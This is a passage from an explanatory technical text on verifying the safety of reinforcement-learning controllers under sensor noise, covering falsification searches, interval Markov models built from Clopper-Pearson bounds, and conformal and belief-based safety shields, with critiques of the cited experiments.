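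The study compared this method with a standard single search on six systems, with three attempts for each. It also tested a version that measures how closely the worst run resembles the worst run without any change, since a large difference suggests that a violation is near. The table gives the smallest change that caused a violation, as a normalized distance from the expected parameters:

| System | Single search | Nested search | Nested, with similarity |
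|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car on a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car between two boundaries | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Cruise control | not possible | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

Any violation the search finds is conclusive for the simulator, because anyone can replay the run. But a search can easily miss violations. The single search found no failure of the lunar lander, yet the nested search found one with a very small change. In the last two rows, the more elaborate version missed smaller violations that the simpler one had found. The 10,000 simulations also can't serve as a statistical sample, because the search chooses them instead of drawing them from the noise distribution.

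The paper includes sensor errors among the possible changes, and the project's web page, *RL Robustness Analysis* (2024), also mentions sensor noise. But the main worked example varies only how strongly a car responds to steering and speed commands. To test robustness to sensor errors, the outer search could vary the bound ε and the inner search could choose errors within that bound.

For the continuous car starting at position 2, such a search should find failures at bounds just above 1.5, where a car at position 1 can get a reading above 2.5 and go left into the kerb. If the smallest bound at which it finds a failure is 1.6, the car's tolerance is below 1.6. The proof with cells of width 0.5 already showed that the car tolerates errors of up to 1, so the limit is between 1 and 1.6. Smaller cells or a longer search could narrow that range.

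## Noise models learned from data and shields built on them

So far, the error probabilities in the lane example were given. For a real camera or vision network, an engineer has to estimate them, and a check of the policy is only as reliable as the estimate. The estimated probabilities form a perception error model, which describes how often the sensor produces each reading in each true state.

### From counts to intervals

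The engineer needs labelled data, meaning readings paired with true states that a simulator or a more accurate instrument provides. Suppose someone places the car at positions 1, 2 and 3 and records 1,000 independent readings at each. The sensor has random off-by-two noise, and the counts happen to match its true probabilities exactly. The table groups the readings by the action that the lane-keeping policy takes:

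| True position | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 850 |
| 2 | 150 | 700 | 150 |
| 3 | 850 | 100 | 50 |

Dividing by 1,000 gives the rates used earlier, but another 1,000 readings would give slightly different ones. The usual remedy is to replace each rate with a Clopper-Pearson interval. There are nine rates, and all nine intervals need to be right at once. If each interval misses its true rate with probability at most 0.05/9, then the probability that any of them misses is at most 0.05. Each interval therefore needs a confidence level of about 99.4%:

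| Event | Observed rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Steering into the kerb from position 1 or 3 | 0.05 | 0.033 to 0.072 |
| Leaving the centre in a given direction | 0.15 | 0.120 to 0.184 |
| Staying at the centre | 0.70 | 0.658 to 0.740 |

An interval Markov chain has a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability instead of a single number. In each state, it allows any probability distribution over next states that satisfies the bounds. An interval decision process also has a choice of actions in each state, with separate bounds for each action.

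The highest probability of a crash within k steps, Mₖ, follows the same recursion as for cells, except that in each uncrashed state the maximum is over the permitted distributions:

Mₖ₊₁(s) = max { Σ μ(s′) · Mₖ(s′) : μ permitted in s }

The model checker can find this maximum easily. It first assigns every next state its lower bound, then adds the remaining probability to the most dangerous next state until that state reaches its upper bound, then to the second most dangerous, and so on until no probability remains. Starting with the safest next state gives the minimum. If an interval decision process uses its actions to represent unknown behaviour of the world, the model checker also maximises over the actions.

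The car stays in the centre with probability at least 0.658, so it leaves with probability at most 0.342, which is a tighter bound than the 0.368 obtained by adding the upper bounds for the two directions. The probability of a crash within two steps is therefore at most 0.342 × 0.072, or about 0.025, and at least 0.260 × 0.033, or about 0.009. So P(G≤2 safe) lies between 0.975 and 0.991, and the true value is 0.985. The uncertainty is larger for longer runs. The true mean number of steps to a crash is 80, but the bounds allow anything from about 50 to about 137.

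Data alone cannot show that an error is impossible. If 1,000 readings at a position include no error of size 2, the upper end of the interval for its probability is still above zero. Even for an off-by-one sensor, a model built only from data gives a lower bound of 0 on P(G safe), because the model allows rare large errors that would eventually crash the car. The model can still give a useful guarantee for a fixed number of steps, but a guarantee for unlimited time needs a reason beyond the data to rule out large errors.

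### Two probabilities in one claim

The engineer can now claim, with 95% confidence, that the car survives two steps with probability at least 0.975. In general, the claim has the form

Pr[ P(φ) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

The inner probability, P(φ), is taken over runs of the car, and the outer one over the datasets that could have been collected. If many engineers repeated the whole procedure, at least 95% of them would get intervals that contain the true rates.

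It would be a mistake to combine the crash risk and the chance that the noise model is wrong into one number. A crash risk of 2.5% means about one crash in 40 runs, but a wrong model can make the stated risk wrong for every run of every car that relies on it. Choosing routes more carefully or averaging over a large fleet won't correct that error.

### A braking car in a simulator

Most states are continuous, so an engineer can't test every one. Cleaveland and colleagues study a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes when a neural network detects it. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin.

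This interval covers only the average rate in the bin. In Cleaveland and colleagues' synthetic test, the probability of detection is 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.38 at 40 metres. With enough data, an interval for the whole bin would shrink to a narrow range around 0.5 and exclude the true rates at both ends. They therefore fit a logistic curve to all the data, measure how much it changes across the bin, and widen the interval by that amount on each side, which would be about 0.24 here. Smaller bins need less widening but contain less data, so their confidence intervals are wider before this adjustment.

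They tested this in the driving simulator CARLA with the object detector YOLO11. To build the model, they collected 181,000 labelled images from 500 drives at 6 metres per second. The specification was that the car never gets within 5 metres of the obstacle. In 500 separate test drives, which started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the car crashed 330 times. They then compared four ways of building the model:

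| Model of the detector | Do its bounds contain the measured result? |
|---|---|
| Observed rates, treated as exact | never |
| Confidence intervals without widening | only with small bins |
| Confidence intervals for the logistic curve | not with small bins |
| Confidence intervals with widening | with every bin width tested |

A check that treated the observed rates as exact would have misjudged how poor the braking system was. The widened intervals are safer but can be very loose, especially with large bins. Their guarantee also assumes that the true detection rate changes no more within a bin than the fitted curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues say this largely held in their tests and leave a theoretical analysis of it to future work.

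### Errors that depend on each other

Clopper-Pearson intervals assume independent samples, and successive video frames are rarely independent. The CARLA data contain about 360 images per drive, so the effective sample size is probably much smaller than 181,000 and the intervals are too narrow.

Persistent errors can also make the bounds wrong when the car is in use. If an engineer tests the earlier sensor that repeats its previous error half the time, and takes each reading in a separate test, the table of counts and the bounds will be the same as before. But a car with this sensor crashes within two steps with probability 0.0575, more than twice the upper bound of 0.025, and lasts 37 steps on average, below the predicted range of 50 to 137. Collecting more readings in the same way would narrow the intervals but not correct the bounds.

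Neither Cleaveland and colleagues nor *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* directly answers this objection. Their interval models cover mild dependence, because the worst case allows the error rates to change within the intervals at every step. The bounds therefore remain valid if the error rates, conditional on the full history, always stay within the intervals. The persistent sensor breaks this condition. After an error of +2, the probability of another is 0.525, while the interval's upper limit is 0.072. Adding the previous error to the state would fix this, but estimating separate rates for each previous error requires recorded sequences of readings and much more data.

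### When conditions change after deployment

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, distinguish two kinds of change. A new policy may visit different states, but it does not change the error rates Z(o | s) within each state, so a model with separate rates for each state remains valid. New weather or a dirty lens does change these rates, and an interval model then remains valid only if the new rates fall within its intervals.

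Confidence intervals are a poor safety margin against such changes because their width depends on the amount of data, not on how much conditions might change. With 1,000 readings per position, the interval for steering into the kerb is 0.033 to 0.072. With 100,000, it would be about 0.048 to 0.052, so the model built from more data would tolerate less fog. An engineer who expects conditions to change has to widen the intervals deliberately.

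*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* instead checks whether an old model fits a new environment. It divides the states into tiles and builds intervals for the estimation errors in each tile. It then collects data in the new environment and, starting from a uniform prior, uses Bayes' rule to work out which error rates are plausible there. Each tile's score is the probability that its new error rates all lie within the old intervals.

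In one experiment, an agent must reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier, and its estimate of the waypoint's position is noisy. The model used 200 estimates in each of 576 tiles. From the starting corner, the probability of success was guaranteed to be at least 0.69. The agent succeeded in every test run in the environment that produced the model, so the guarantee was conservative, largely because of the tile width. In one test, the guaranteed probability was only 0.036 with tiles of width 1, but 0.695 with tiles of width 0.75.

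The paper then shifted the position estimates by a constant:

| Shift | Success rate | Median score over the tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 0.505 | 0 |
| 2.70 | 0.176 | 0 |
| 3.00 | 0.025 | 0 |

The score separates these cases perfectly, but they are easy cases. The paper left out shifts between 0 and 2.45 because those environments could not be clearly labeled as inside or outside the model. An engineer would most need help with these shifts, which do some damage but make the agent fail less than half the time.

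The median also can't serve as the confidence in the final claim. A median of 0.7 means that half the tiles score at least 0.7, and the others could all score 0. The paper uses the median rather than the minimum because tiles with little data make the minimum very low. Even the minimum is too high, since the claim requires every tile to fit. The method updates each tile separately, so the probability that all of them fit is the product of their scores, which is about 0.35 for ten tiles that score 0.9 each.

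A second experiment applies the method to noisy camera images. A car must build up momentum to climb out of a valley, and a vision network estimates its position. Under the model, the car is guaranteed to reach the goal with probability at least 0.9991 from two reported starting states. In both, the car is already on the final slope, moving fast towards the goal and only a few steps away, whereas it usually starts at the bottom of the valley.

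### Shields that use sets of possible states

A perception error model can also help while the policy is running, as part of a shield that blocks unsafe actions. Blocking them is fairly simple if the shield has the true state, but if it has only the reading, the same error can mislead both the shield and the policy. For example, at position 1 with a reading of 3, the lane-keeping policy goes left, and a shield that uses only the reading allows the move.

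Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, give the shield a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. They obtain the set by conformal prediction, which works with any classifier that gives a probability for each state:

1. Take labelled images that the network did not see in training.
2. Score each image by 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true state, so a high score means a bad mistake.
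3. Choose a cutoff that covers the desired share of scores. For 95% coverage with 999 images, this is the 950th smallest score.
4. For a new image, include every state whose score would be at or below the cutoff.

The set then contains the true state with probability at least 0.95, provided that the new image and the earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A less accurate network produces larger sets but does not weaken this guarantee.

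The shield permits an action only if the action is safe in every state in the set. Suppose the car is at position 1 and the set is {1, 2, 3}. Going left is unsafe at 1 and going right is unsafe at 3, so the shield permits only "stay". If the set is instead {2, 3}, it omits the true position, and the shield lets the car go left into the kerb. If the set includes one state where only "left" is safe and another where only "right" is safe, the shield permits no action.

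The 95% is an average over all states. If only 5% of the images show the car near a kerb, the sets could miss the true position in every one of those images and still reach 95% overall.

### What follows over many steps

Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound for many steps only when perception is perfect. Suppose that after any permitted action, some later behaviour keeps the risk of failure within a fixed number of steps to at most λ. If the agent starts safe and never gets stuck, the probability that it fails within n steps is at most

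1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With λ = 0.1 and n = 30, this is 0.96, so the bound says almost nothing. With λ = 0.001 it is 0.03.

With imperfect perception, even the guarantee for a single step remains unproved. The shield changes which actions the agent takes, and therefore which states it visits, so the images it sees may no longer resemble the calibration images. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shield running, recalibrating, and repeating, but they leave this to future work. If the coverage held at every step, the probability of missing the true state at least once in 30 steps would be at most 30 times the error rate, whether or not the errors are independent. This bound is 0.15 for 99.5% coverage, but for 95% coverage it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

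They tested the shield on a simulated robot, standing in for an aircraft, that follows the centre line of a taxiway. The robot's state combines one of five sideways positions with one of three headings. They collected 5,500 camera images, used some to train and calibrate the network, and set aside 15% to measure how often the network outputs each set in each state. The model checker PRISM then computed the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and finishing for runs of up to 30 steps.

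Higher coverage made failures rarer but left the robot stuck more often. At 95% coverage, the robot finished more often than with an ordinary shield that relies on the network's single estimate. At 99% and 99.5%, it finished less often because it got stuck. The probabilities behind these comparisons assume the measured rates are exact, although the rates come from only about 55 test images per state.

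### Shields that track probabilities

A prediction set for one image doesn't use earlier images. Scarbro and Mangal's shield instead updates a belief over the states after every action and reading. Because they know the error rates only as intervals, the shield tracks a range of beliefs.

In their small example, there are two states and the action does not change the state. The belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent then gets a reading that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new belief in state 1 is

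0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) = 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield permits it at a required probability of 0.5 and blocks it at 0.6. With more states, the exact range of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute, so the shield encloses it in a box by linear programming.

As before, the guarantee is a probability bound that holds with a chosen confidence in the data. The agent stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ, where β is the required probability that an action is safe and γ is the lowest probability that a safe action keeps the agent safe for one step. The bound also holds if the error rates vary over time within their intervals. With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and H = 20, the guaranteed probability is 0.36. In the taxiing task, the agent avoided failure in 66% of runs at this setting.

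Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields over 200 runs each, all with the same reinforcement learning policy. For each shield, the table shows the setting with the fewest failures. In the obstacle task, an agent has to tell 50 states apart using only three readings.

| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Obstacles: failed | Obstacles: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
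| One belief from estimated rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Sample of possible beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8% | 86% |
| Box around all possible beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

The box shield reduced failures compared with a single belief, but in the obstacle task it let the agent finish only 14% of runs, compared with 32% for the single belief. It was also 100 to 100,000 times slower than lighter shields and impractical for the two larger tasks. In one of those, balancing a pole on a cart, it would have added little, because the readings almost identify the state and every shield tested let the agent finish at least 97% of runs.

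On a version of the taxiing task with the conformal shield's own perception data, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5% and finished in 2%. The box shield failed in 32%, got stuck in 46% and finished in 22%. When Scarbro and Mangal instead chose the settings that gave the most finished runs, the conformal shield finished in 25% and the single-belief shield in 38%. A designer who can hand over to a human pilot may prefer a shield that often gets stuck. If the system can't safely stop, getting stuck may be as bad as failing.

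Some shields track only which states are possible, not how probable each one is. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides a large model into parts, such as the quadrants of a grid, and builds a smaller shield for each. The paper reports handling environments about a hundred times larger than earlier methods could. These shields guarantee, without needing error rates, that the agent never enters an unsafe state. But they treat a state with a probability of 0.0001 like one with a probability of 0.49. In Scarbro and Mangal's taxiing task, an earlier shield of this kind blocked almost every run at the start.

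### Uncertain dynamics with accurate readings

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the agent's state is always known but the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) are not. They estimate these probabilities from samples and put Clopper-Pearson intervals around them.

Their shield gives the agent a budget, which is the highest probability of breaking the specification that it is still allowed. Suppose the budget is 0.05, and an action leads with probability at most 0.1 to a state where the unavoidable risk is at least 0.2, and otherwise to a state with no unavoidable risk. The shield permits the action because its worst-case unavoidable risk is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which is below the budget. It can then assign a budget of 0.2 to the bad state and 0.033 to the other, since 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.033 is about 0.05.

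The expected budget never grows, so the total risk stays below the original limit over a run of any length. This is a much stronger guarantee than (βγ)ᴴ, which shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The shield also permits every policy that is safe under all transition probabilities within the intervals.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the interval shields on media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The interval shields met it, but with lower rewards at first, which improved with more data. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, however, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each safety figure comes from only 15 evaluation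 runs for each of three random seeds, so the experiments are a rough check on the theorem.

The budget shield would not protect the lane-keeping car from sensor errors. If the car were at position 1 but the sensor read 3, the shield would use the risk of going left from position 3, which is zero. It would allow the move, and the car would hit the kerb. Scarbro and Mangal's shield could block that action, but it assumes that the dynamics are known exactly. Neither shield's guarantee covers a robot with both a noisy camera and uncertain steering.
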